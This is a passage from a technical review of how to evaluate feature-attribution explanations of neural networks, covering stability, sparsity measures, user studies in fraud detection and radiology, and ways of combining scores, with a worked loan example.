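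*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. In the bank example, a faithful ranking puts x1 above x4 for one network and below it for the other. A ranking that is the same for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the order of x1 and x4 open.

In one experiment, which appears to use boosted decision trees and not neural networks, 50 models trained with different random seeds disagreed about the order of 23% of feature pairs. The figure was 37% when the test cases also differed between models. The effect of retraining is therefore best measured by explaining the same cases for every model.

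In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 neural networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the initial weights, the order of the training data, which units were randomly switched off during training, or all three. They compared explanations only between networks of similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input.

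On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally reduced the top-k overlap more than changing only the order of the data or the switched-off units. These differences were smaller on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10% of an image contains hundreds of values, but two random rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, whatever the number of features. The image networks also had a different design, so the smaller differences could be due to the data, the network or both.

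Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on their smaller datasets, while rerunning the explanation caused more on the larger ones. A lender with 45,000 records may therefore gain more from extra baseline rows than from stabilizing training.

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) added the condition that explanations should agree only when the networks classify the same input correctly. They trained five image networks, each on all but a different fifth of the data. For each image, they compared the heatmap from the network that was not trained on it with the heatmaps from the four that were. Their consistency score is high when heatmaps are similar if both networks are correct and different if only one is.

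Damaging the networks with random noise or wrong training labels lowered the agreement and consistency scores but not a standard faithfulness score. Agreement across retrained networks therefore depends on the networks as well as the explanation method, so agreement scores belong partly in the checklist's section on the network.

Fel and colleagues measured the distance between heatmaps as 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. This measure wrongly treats opposite rankings as identical. For example, the two bank networks' attributions have a rank correlation of −1, so the distance between them is 0. An exact reversal is unlikely with thousands of pixels but quite possible with a few fields on a loan form.

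A developer looking for a spurious feature may not need each heatmap to be stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations (2025)* compares the importance of image regions, rather than individual pixels, across networks. Its main correlations remained highly stable when networks with two common image architectures were retrained with different random seeds. An assessor who wants to know whether networks tend to use the corner of an X-ray should measure the stability of that finding.

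### Erratic networks

The main objection to stability as a criterion is that a faithful explanation of an erratic network should be erratic. Agarwal and colleagues make this point themselves. In the example network, moving from input (1, 0.505, 0.5, 1) to (1, 0.495, 0.5, 1) lowers the score only from 3.01 to 3, but B jumps from (3, 2, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 0, 0), a ratio of 283. B is still correct about the effect of tiny changes at both inputs, because a tiny increase in x2 raises the score at the first and has no effect at the second.

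Measuring change relative to the network's behaviour answers the objection only if the tester measures the relevant behaviour. Relative output stability still gives B a very poor value of 141, because the score hardly moved. Relative representation stability gives 1.41, because the output of the network's non-linear unit fell by 100%, from 0.005 to 0. In a larger network, the tester would have to choose a layer, and a change in that layer might not affect the final decision.

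Another reply is to make the network smoother. Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, compared ordinary training with three ways of doing this. The results below are for VGG19, an image network, explained with integrated gradients:

| Training | Maximum sensitivity | Lipschitz estimate | Faithfulness correlation | Accuracy |
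|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.635 | 43.5 | −0.02 | 96.2% |
| Penalty on changes inside the network | 0.004 | 15.0 | −0.01 | 93.1% |
| Penalty on the slope of the logits | 0.002 | 21.9 | 0.00 | 92.9% |
| Training on deliberately misleading images | 0.060 | 16.7 | −0.03 | 94.1% |

All three methods made the explanations much more stable, although which method was best depends on the stability measure. The faithfulness correlation stayed near zero throughout, so by that test the explanations did not become noticeably more faithful. On a second network, PreResNet10, the correlation rose from −0.02 to between 0.06 and 0.22, while accuracy fell from 97% to 90% or lower.

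Fel and colleagues tested networks with a fixed limit on how fast their outputs can change as their inputs change. The consistency score for plain gradients rose from 0.15 to 0.81, with similar accuracy, although the score fell for Grad-CAM++, one of the seven methods. Adding such a limit is therefore a reasonable option for a developer who can still train the network, but it does not help an auditor, who has to explain the network already in use.

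The objection does not apply to repeated runs. If the network, input and intended baseline are fixed, any difference between two explanations comes from the method, so the assessor can treat it as an error.

Stability under retraining is harder to judge. An applicant may reasonably object if the main reason for refusal changes from x1 to x4 after an update that changed no decisions. Apicella and colleagues suggest combining the attributions of several networks and reporting how much they vary. At the bank, the average of the two explanations is (1.5, 1, 1, 1.5), which describes neither network. The lender could treat this average as a sign that the data do not determine the reason, but the notice should still explain the network that made the decision.

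For small input changes, the assessor can repeat the faithfulness test at both inputs to check whether an unstable explanation is justified. B passes for tiny changes on either side of its jump but fails for complete removals, which a refused applicant is more likely to ask about. At (1, 0.505, 0.5, 1), B predicts that setting x2 to 0 will lower the score by 1.01, but it drops by only 0.01.

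## Measuring sparsity and testing human readability

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still be too long for anyone to use. Most papers check for this with a sparsity formula, which a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second. Tests with people take far longer, and a large one from April 2026 found that sparsity poorly predicted how people perceived the explanations.

### Four measures of sparsity

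The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of features with a non-zero attribution. For the example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, explanations A (3, 1, 1, 0), B (3, 2, 2, 0) and C (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) all have three. This count is sensitive to tiny values. An estimate of 0.01 for x4 would raise it to four, though no reader would notice the difference. Saifullah and colleagues also use a version that counts only features above a threshold, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. If a feature must hold more than 5% of the total weight, each explanation still has three features, but at 15%, C has only one.

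The next two measures use each feature's share of the total weight, ignoring signs:

pi = |φi| / (|φ1| + … + |φd|)

The shares are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) for A and (0.43, 0.29, 0.29, 0) for B, while C's weights already add up to 1. Bhatt and colleagues define complexity as the entropy of these shares:

H = −(p1·ln p1 + … + pd·ln pd)

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the weight and ln d when all d features have equal weight. For four features, that maximum is 1.39. A feature with zero weight adds nothing to the entropy. Saifullah and colleagues normalize entropy so that they can compare documents with different numbers of features.

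The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of incomes, needs the shares in order from smallest to largest. If p(k) is the kth share in that order, then

G = 1 − 2 × the sum of p(k)·(d − k + 0.5)/d

A high value means a sparse explanation. *H-Sets* (2026), which uses this formula for image classifiers, gives the value as 1 when a single feature has all the weight. The formula actually gives 1 − 1/d for d features, so the maximum is 0.75 for four features and almost 1 for an image. Gini values for a short loan form and a photograph are therefore not directly comparable.

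The fourth measure, effective complexity, requires running the network. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez hold the k features with the largest attributions at their actual values, let the others vary, and find the smallest k that keeps the average error below a chosen tolerance. The table uses a simpler version that sets the other features to 0.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sparser is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
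| Non-zero attributions | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lower |
| Entropy | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.64 | Lower |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.60 | Higher |
| Effective complexity, score within 0.5 of the full 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lower |
| Effective complexity, score at least 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | Lower |

C scores best on entropy and Gini even though it doesn't depend on the network. Putting all the weight on one randomly chosen feature would score even better.

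Effective complexity corrects this only if the tolerance suits the purpose. Every explanation needs x1, x2 and x3 to reach a nearly full score. But a bank that refuses anyone who scores 2.5 or more may only want to know which features are enough for a refusal. A and B need only x1, which they rank first and which scores 3 alone. C ranks x2 first, which scores 0 alone, so it needs two features if the assessor breaks its tie by adding x1 next, and three if the assessor adds x3 next. Counting the features needed for a refusal is close to the sufficiency test for faithfulness, so a checklist that scores both counts much of the same evidence twice.

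Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried the measure on a neural network that sorts news by topic. For one 25-word excerpt, three gradient-based methods gave every word a non-zero attribution, so counting non-zero attributions could not distinguish the methods. Effective complexity did distinguish them: it was 17 words for the plain gradient, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input, and 6 for integrated gradients. The researchers then kept each method's words and replaced the rest with random ones. The predicted topic stayed the same in 75% to 77% of the altered texts for all three methods, so the six words preserved the prediction about as well as the 17. One excerpt is not enough to rank the methods.

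Entropy and the Gini index can also rank explanations differently. An explanation that splits its weight equally between two of four features has an entropy of 0.69 and a Gini index of 0.50. One that gives 79% to a single feature and 7% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.74 and a Gini index of 0.54. The first is sparser by entropy and the second by Gini. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the same conflict on real images. A method that put its weight on a few isolated pixels scored better on Gini, while the paper's own method, which gave the background little weight, scored better on entropy.

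*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) proposed six properties that a sparsity measure should have, and Gini was the only common measure with all six. This supports Gini more strongly on mathematical grounds than on practical ones. In this example, an applicant would probably rather read two reasons than four, which favors entropy.

### What a sparsity score leaves out

Entropy and Gini depend on the sizes of the attributions, not on which features have them. Swapping the weights of x1 and x4 in explanation A would give (0, 1, 1, 3), which is exactly as sparse but badly wrong. On images, a heatmap concentrated on the object can score about the same as one concentrated on a few noisy pixels.

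A network may also rely on many features. If a lender's network gives ten facts equal weight, a faithful explanation for an applicant with all ten has the worst possible entropy and a Gini index of 0. A lender who chose the sparsest explanation method in this case would get the one that left out the most of what the network used. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies classifiers of satellite and aerial images, warns that complexity metrics can underrate explanations that spread their weight evenly.

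Averaging usually makes explanations less sparse. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average has the highest entropy possible for two features. Similarly, the explanations from the two bank networks in the previous section each have an entropy of 0.95, but their average, (1.5, 1, 1, 1.5), has an entropy of 1.37. A developer who averages explanations to make them steadier may therefore leave the reader with no main reason. Bhatt and colleagues designed ways of combining explanations that keep the entropy no higher than that of any original.

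Papers often infer directly from a sparsity score how well readers will understand an explanation. *H-Sets* says that sparsity evaluates comprehensibility, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) says that higher sparsity makes explanations more comprehensible. But *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) calls this link an assumption.

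Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but acknowledge that the formulas mostly measure the explanation's size. They add that entropy may not match how people think of complexity. They cite experiments in which the burden of reading an explanation affected how useful it was, which gives some support for using size to stand for mental effort. But an assessor cannot tell from those results whether lowering entropy from 1.08 to 0.95 makes any difference to a reader.

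### Networks trained to use few features

A developer can shorten explanations by changing how the network is trained. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, trained networks on examples altered slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this training shrinks the weights of weakly relevant features in a single-layer network more than ordinary training. In experiments with deeper networks on images of digits and clothing, it made both integrated gradients and DeepSHAP attributions much sparser by the Gini index, with little loss of accuracy.

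They compared it with L1 regularization, which penalizes the size of the network's weights. L1 regularization worked almost as well for logistic regression but clearly worse for the deep networks. In a deep network, sparse weights do not guarantee a sparse explanation.

Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, limited what the network can use in the first place. A gating network looks at the whole input and gives each feature a gate between 0 and 1. A second network predicts from the features multiplied by their gates. Training minimizes

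prediction error + λ1 × (number of open gates) + λ2 × (differences between the gates of similar inputs)

The second term makes the explanation short and the third makes it stable. On handwritten digits, these networks were about 98% accurate using a median of six or seven of the 784 pixels. On one biomedical dataset with 5,748 features, a version with a linear second network was 92.6% accurate using a median of six features, while an ordinary network using all the features was 62.6% accurate. The test sets had only 35 cases, and an ordinary network easily overfits with so many features and so few examples.

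A short list of this kind can still mislead. The gating network receives the whole image, so it could identify a 7 and then always open the gate for the same blank pixel in the corner. The second network would learn that an open gate there means 7. The explanation would correctly include the one pixel that the second network used, but not why the first network selected it. Yang and colleagues suspect that TabNet, a competing design, does something like this, because it selected several blank pixels and was still 96.8% accurate.

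Yang and colleagues' own networks may have this problem. The pixels they selected for different digits hardly overlapped, and a simple clustering method sorted the digits with over 96% accuracy from the selected pixels, up from about 55% on the full images. They take this as a sign that the pixels are informative, but accuracy would also be high if the choice of pixels gave away the digit. To test this, an assessor could train a simple classifier on the gates without the pixel values. If that classifier recognized the digits, much of the decision would lie in the gating network, which the short list of pixels does not explain.

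### How to test readability with people

In one common test, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the network will do. An assessor could show loan officers explanation B for the applicant who scores 5 and ask what the score would be if the applicant corrected both x2 and x3. An officer who subtracts the two attributions from 5 would predict 1, but the network gives 3.

Participants can understand an explanation correctly and still answer a question about the network wrongly. To distinguish misreading from an explanation that does not fit the question, the assessor can ask participants what the explanation shows before asking about the network. The assessor also needs a group that sees no explanations, since people can often guess the output from the input.

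Another test asks participants to find the network's errors. The researcher includes wrong predictions, or plants a fault such as reliance on an X-ray marker, and records how often people notice. This is the closest test to a developer's work. The results for correct and wrong predictions need separate reporting, as an invented example shows:

| Out of 100 predictions, 80 of them right | Without explanations | With explanations |
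|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accept | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions that people reject | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 70 | 78 |

The explanations mostly make people more willing to agree with the classifier. Overall accuracy rises by eight points, but people catch only a fifth as many of the classifier's errors as before.

Accuracy and time on a real task show whether an explanation is useful in practice, but not whether it is faithful, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave. Time is also hard to interpret alone, because a quick decision may mean that the explanation was easy to read or that the participant skipped it.

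Ratings of clarity, trust or satisfaction, including the clinicians' scales in CLIX-M, are the cheapest option. They can identify an explanation that people find unreadable, but they cannot show that people understood it correctly. Applicants might well find C the clearest of the three explanations, since it gives one dominant reason. But an applicant who acted on it would correct x2, score 3 and still be refused. Correcting x1 would have lowered the score to 2 and secured the loan. Assessors can check for this weakness by including C as a control. If participants rate it as highly as A, their ratings do not measure whether the reasons are true.

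Interviews and think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they work, help researchers find out why people misread an explanation. They are more useful during the design stage than for producing a final score.

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) found 82 user studies that met their criteria. They report that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Of the 274 healthcare papers in their final check, 84 had no evaluation with users, and another 19 tested a simulated AI instead of a working model.

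Clarity ratings and performance can differ because clarity depends mostly on the explanation, while performance also depends on how hard the case is, whether the network is right, and whether the explanation adds anything to what the person can already see. A clear reason for a wrong prediction can make the prediction more convincing.

### A study of fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this directly in April 2026 by comparing eight variants of Shapley values, which differ only in what replaces an absent feature. The five datasets covered maternal health, two kinds of credit, income, and payment card fraud. The classifiers were logistic regression and boosted trees, not neural networks. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the card data is proprietary.

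Thirty-seven people completed 3,735 case reviews. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although most of the 37 already knew about Shapley values. In each review they saw the model's score and the applicant's or customer's data. Some reviews had no explanation, for comparison. The others included a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Reviewers decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called any explanation clear or confusing. The layout was the same throughout, and the analysis adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

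The last three columns of the table are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means higher odds. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Average sparsity rank (1 is sparsest) | Deletion area (low is good) | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.97 | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
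| Feature means | 4.39 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 5.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal (each feature drawn separately) | 4.98 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 5.68 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual, from a search | 5.17 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Filtered conditional (cases with chosen outputs) | 2.15 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

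No variant reliably improved accuracy. The highest estimate, 1.19, is compatible with values from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a modest benefit remains possible. The classifier's errors had a far larger effect, with people much less accurate when its score was further from the truth. Explanations did not reliably speed up the slowest reviews either, and a typical review took about 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

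Confidence, unlike accuracy, rose substantially with conditional, counterfactual and mean replacement. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output. The result is a warning, but greater confidence with unchanged accuracy does not by itself show that people accepted more wrong predictions.

The computed metrics predicted people's judgments poorly. The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. The filtered variant was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but people also found it confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and the researchers report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence.

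The chart always showed four features, so a sparser explanation had more unequal bars but was no shorter to read. The study therefore does not test whether two reasons are easier to understand than ten. The sparsity measure divides the sum of the attributions' absolute values by the square root of the sum of their squares, so it falls as an explanation becomes sparser. The direction reported in that last finding is right only if the researchers allowed for this. The table offers weak support for it. The least sparse variant raised confidence most, but the second least sparse barely changed it.

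Another complication is that the explanations came from a neural network trained to imitate each variant, because computing exact values would have been too slow. Its top feature matched that of a slower, more precise calculation in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, but in only 63% for conditional replacement and 53% for the counterfactual search. The top feature was therefore most often wrong for the two variants that raised confidence most.

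Oliveira e Silva and colleagues advise using metrics such as deletion to debug explanations, not to replace tests with people. The evidence supports this for forms with named fields, but they caution that results may differ for images and text.

### Physicians and chest X-rays

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, May 2026) surveyed 33 people, about 15% of them medical students and the rest physicians. Participants rated eight ways of explaining an AI diagnosis from a chest X-ray, plus no explanation, on scales from 1 to 5.

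| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around the diseased area | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps, the usual output of attribution methods for images, scored worse than no explanation on three of the four scales. A chatbot scored about as well as a report on understandability but worse on the other scales.

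The participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each format. Across all formats, half of them trusted false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite combination, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With so few cases per format, the particular X-rays may explain some of the differences.

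The study compares formats more than it compares explanations of a classifier. Wagner and Schlippe assembled their examples from several datasets and systems, and added some of the reports and boxes themselves. A box shows where the disease is supposed to be and a report describes the image as a radiologist would, but neither has to reflect how a network reached its diagnosis. The speed scores are also opinions, since nobody timed the participants. A developer can reasonably conclude that physicians want more than a heatmap, but a fluent report would still have to pass the faithfulness gate.

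### When explanations helped

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies with clinicians and other medical users. None reported a negative overall opinion of explanations. However, the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians, and many measured only opinions, so these results are weaker evidence about performance than they might seem.

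A few studies found better performance. In a 2025 study, Cabitza and colleagues gave 16 spine surgeons and radiologists 18 difficult X-rays of possible spinal fractures, and a neural network supplied heatmaps supporting different diagnoses for them to compare. Accuracy and confidence rose, particularly among experienced users, while less experienced users found the system more demanding. Gambetti and colleagues classify the participants' opinion of the system as neutral, so a survey alone would not have shown the benefit.

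Brennan and colleagues (2019) studied a system that estimates the risk of complications after surgery and shows the three most important factors. On a measure of how well physicians reclassified patients, their risk assessments improved by 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. The system used random forests and an extension of linear models, not neural networks. Some of the gain may have come from the risk estimate rather than the three factors.

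Other studies found that people's opinions of explanations did not match their performance. Matthiesen and colleagues (2021) used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions of dangerous heart rhythms. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence but did not change their decisions. In a 2024 study of neurological diagnosis by Gombolay and colleagues, participants considered decision trees the most explainable format, but higher explainability ratings were associated with worse performance.

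Ellenrieder and colleagues (2023) used the most informative design in the review. Radiologists worked with a neural network that performed either well or badly, with or without heatmaps from integrated gradients. They learned from the good network even without heatmaps, and learned more with them. Those who worked with the bad network learned false lessons, but the heatmaps reduced this effect. Including a deliberately poor network lets an assessor check whether an explanation helps people doubt wrong predictions as well as accept right ones.

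## Combining the scores into a verdict

After scoring every criterion, the assessor still has to decide whether anyone should use the explanation. The scores come in different units, so a common shortcut is to rank the candidate explanations on each test and add up the ranks. For the example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, this shortcut picks the only explanation that was produced without using the network.

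In the table, 1 is the best rank, tied candidates share their ranks, and the lowest total wins.

| Test at (1, 1, 1, 1) | A (3, 1, 1, 0) | B (3, 2, 2, 0) | C (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score after removing the top feature | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Stability (maximum sensitivity, r = 0.1) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Entropy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Monotonicity (rising score) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |

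C ranks last on the removal test, but that test counts for only a quarter of the total score. A faithfulness gate excludes C before the scores are added, because C stays the same when the tester randomizes the network's weights.

Removing C also eliminates B's half-point lead over A. When only A and B are ranked, each has a total of 6, even though no score has changed. Rank totals depend on which methods are compared, so adding a few weak methods to a benchmark can change which strong method ranks first.

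### Averages, weights, gates and thresholds

An average makes sense when a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result on another. A lender might accept a slightly longer list of reasons if it changes less between runs. But a short, stable list of the wrong reasons is no use to an applicant, so good scores for length and stability should not make up for a poor score on faithfulness.

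The verdict also depends on how the scores are averaged. Raw scores have different ranges, so a stability measure with no upper limit can outweigh a correlation that never exceeds 1. One remedy is to rescale each test so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the example, the rescaled scores average 0.43 for A and 0.67 for both B and C, excluding the monotonicity test, which every candidate passed. Ranks also avoid differences in units but ignore how far apart the scores are, so A would still be third on stability if its attributions had moved by 30 instead of 0.3.

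Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods for document networks by rank. They averaged the metrics within each criterion before comparing criteria. Nine of their 17 metrics measure faithfulness and only two measure stability, so a single average over all 17 would have accidentally given faithfulness more than half the weight. They also tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant. On sparseness, for example, most methods were statistically indistinguishable even though their average ranks were far apart.

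Weights determine how much a better score on one criterion can make up for a worse score on another. Doubling the weight of the removal test in the example changes the totals to 10, 9.5 and 10.5, which puts C last. If the assessor then adds the Gini index, the totals become 12, 12.5 and 11.5, and C is first again. The Gini index measures nearly the same thing as entropy, so adding it reverses the verdict while providing little new information. Weights are easiest to justify when someone knows how much harm each kind of failure does. When nobody does, the assessor can at least try a range of weights and report whether the winner changes.

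Making one test a gate is justified when failing it makes the other scores meaningless. The gate needs a threshold, and a lenient one may let everything through. For example, C beats a random choice on the removal test, so it would pass a gate that required only that.

Thresholds should be based on a control or on the decision the user has to make, not on an arbitrary pass mark such as 0.7. At a minimum, a score should beat that of a random ranking by more than chance would explain. For the lender, a useful threshold would limit how often two runs on the same file give an applicant different reasons.

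The remaining option is to publish the scores side by side without a total. This profile suits readers with different purposes, since a developer and a lender can reach different decisions from the same table, though each still has to weigh the criteria. The most defensible procedure is to apply the gates, publish the profiles of the candidates that pass, and use weights only if someone has to choose among several. The lender in the example doesn't need weights, because B is wrong about what happens when an applicant corrects x2 and x3 together. B therefore fails the lender's gate, and only A is left.

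### The FDA researchers' scorecard

In June 2025, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, present it as a way to start a discussion, and it is not a regulatory requirement. The descriptive half covers the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The other half scores four criteria in a fixed order:

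1. Consistency, their name for stability.
2. Plausibility.
3. Fidelity, their name for faithfulness.
4. Usefulness to clinicians doing the task.

They tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The network was a Faster R-CNN, a detector that locates objects in an image, not a plain classifier. It had been perfect on images like those used for training, which had lesions 7 mm in radius, so the researchers tested it on 5 mm lesions to produce some errors. They compared heatmaps from Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect on the output, and Eigen CAM, which shows the main pattern in the network's internal activations.

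To test stability, Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy remained stable. One of their examples rotates the image by 50 degrees, much more than a patient's slight movement would, so a change in that heatmap is a weaker reason for concern.

Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM's. Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. When the researchers covered the region each heatmap highlighted most, the network's accuracy fell for Ablation CAM's regions but not for Eigen CAM's. This suggests that Eigen CAM highlighted areas the network did not need.

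Lago and colleagues' illustration of fidelity is less convincing. In their two examples, covering the highlighted region left the prediction unchanged, so neither region was necessary for it. Covering the region changed the heatmap a lot in one example and only a little in the other, and they count the large change as a sign of higher fidelity. The same change would count as a fault in a stability test.

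Lago and colleagues set no pass marks for the scorecard. They say explanations must pass the first three criteria before clinicians spend time on them, but leave each team to define and justify the thresholds for its own application. They also did not test usefulness. The case study therefore shows that a team can fill in most of the scorecard and that one heatmap method beat another, but not whether either was good enough for clinical use.

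### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) used a study of 30 neurosurgeons to help draw up five items. An explanation should be understandable to clinicians, relevant to their reasoning, truthful about the network, informative in its plausibility, and fast enough for the task. It must pass the truthfulness (faithfulness) item before it is assessed on plausibility.

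The plausibility item is unusual because it measures whether heatmaps look more reasonable when the network is right than when it is wrong, rather than whether they agree with doctors. If there is such a difference, a doctor could use an odd heatmap as a warning that the network may be wrong.

Jin and colleagues applied the list to 16 heatmap methods on networks that grade brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, and to 12 of the methods on networks that look for torn cartilage in the knee. Here are the truthfulness results for five of them:

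| Method | Removal test, brain | Removal test, knee | Scan-type ranking, brain | Scan-type ranking, knee | Synthetic tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | −0.44 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.43 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.58 | −0.32 | 0.22 |

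A removal score of 0 means that the heatmap did no better than a random one. The next two columns show whether the heatmap ranks the types of scan, or the three views of the knee, by how much each matters to the network's performance. For the last column, the researchers built images in which a tumour's shape on one type of scan determined the right answer. They confirmed that the network relied on that scan, then measured how much of the heatmap's weight on that scan fell inside the tumour.

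Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods met the truthfulness item on both tasks. SmoothGrad was significantly better than the rest at ranking the brain scans, but it put only 3% of its weight in the right place on the synthetic tumours. Success on the brain task did not predict success on the knee task.

The failure on the knee task is clearer than the one on the brain task. No heatmap beat a random one on the knee task, but several did so by a wide margin on the brain task, where the researchers acknowledge that they had no benchmark for a pass and did not know how to weight the metrics. Even the knee result may have another explanation, because a removal test has little chance of telling good heatmaps from bad ones if removing parts of the image hardly affects the network. For the one knee network whose curves the researchers show, performance averaged between 0.70 and 0.78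 over the course of the removal, regardless of the order in which parts were removed, while the intact networks averaged only 0.79.

Occlusion came closest to passing the plausibility item. Its median agreement with the tumour outline was 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. But the two ranges overlapped so much that a doctor could not have used a single heatmap to spot an error, and on the knee both medians were 0.20. Occlusion also took almost half an hour per brain scan, which might rule it out on the speed item.

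A ranking would have hidden these results because it always puts some method first. On the knee task, the top method on the removal test scored zero. Gates allow an assessor to conclude that no candidate is good enough, as Jin and colleagues did.

### Whether plausibility or faithfulness comes first

The two medical checklists apply their tests in different orders. Lago and colleagues test plausibility first because an explanation that clinicians find implausible "may lack meaningful insight", however well it reflects the network. They also want to save clinicians' time by rejecting poor explanations early.

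Jin and colleagues object that doctors use plausibility to judge the network. A doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because an unfaithful heatmap looks implausible. Developers who choose the method with the most plausible heatmaps may end up with one that makes wrong diagnoses look convincing.

Saving time is a good reason to leave user studies until last, but it does not favour plausibility over faithfulness, since neither test needs a clinician to look at each heatmap. Plausibility tests usually need experts to mark the diseased area in every image, whereas testing faithfulness by randomizing the network's weights needs no expert. Lago and colleagues did not need experts to mark their images because they used synthetic mammograms, which come with known lesions.

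Their order also discards useful evidence. Lago and colleagues agree that a faithful heatmap can look implausible because the classifier is flawed, as with the corner markers on X-rays. If a heatmap must pass a plausibility test to be considered further, such a heatmap is rejected before anyone learns of the flaw.

Raters can easily confuse whether a heatmap matches their own reasoning with whether it accurately shows the network's. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) asked six neurosurgeons to rate heatmaps for a brain-tumour task. One gave a heatmap 75 out of 100 although it located the tumour very well, explaining that "I would like it to prioritize the T1C (modality) instead". T1C is the scan this surgeon relies on. The network may have relied on a different one, in which case the surgeon marked the heatmap down for correctly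 showing which scan the network used.

Assessors should check faithfulness before plausibility. If a faithful explanation is implausible, the assessor should record that as a finding about the network. A hospital may well refuse to use the network for that reason, but replacing the heatmap method would not help. Plausibility ratings are also a weak basis for a pass/fail test. In the study behind the guidelines, the physicians' agreement with one another scored 0.53, below the customary minimum of 0.67.

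### A clear winner and a mixed profile

Some sets of scores hardly need a rule for combining them. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) compared four explanation methods on a recurrent neural network that classifies security alerts at an Estonian university as important or irrelevant. The network classified 99.6% of 4,000 test alerts correctly. The scores below are averages over 2,000 of those alerts.

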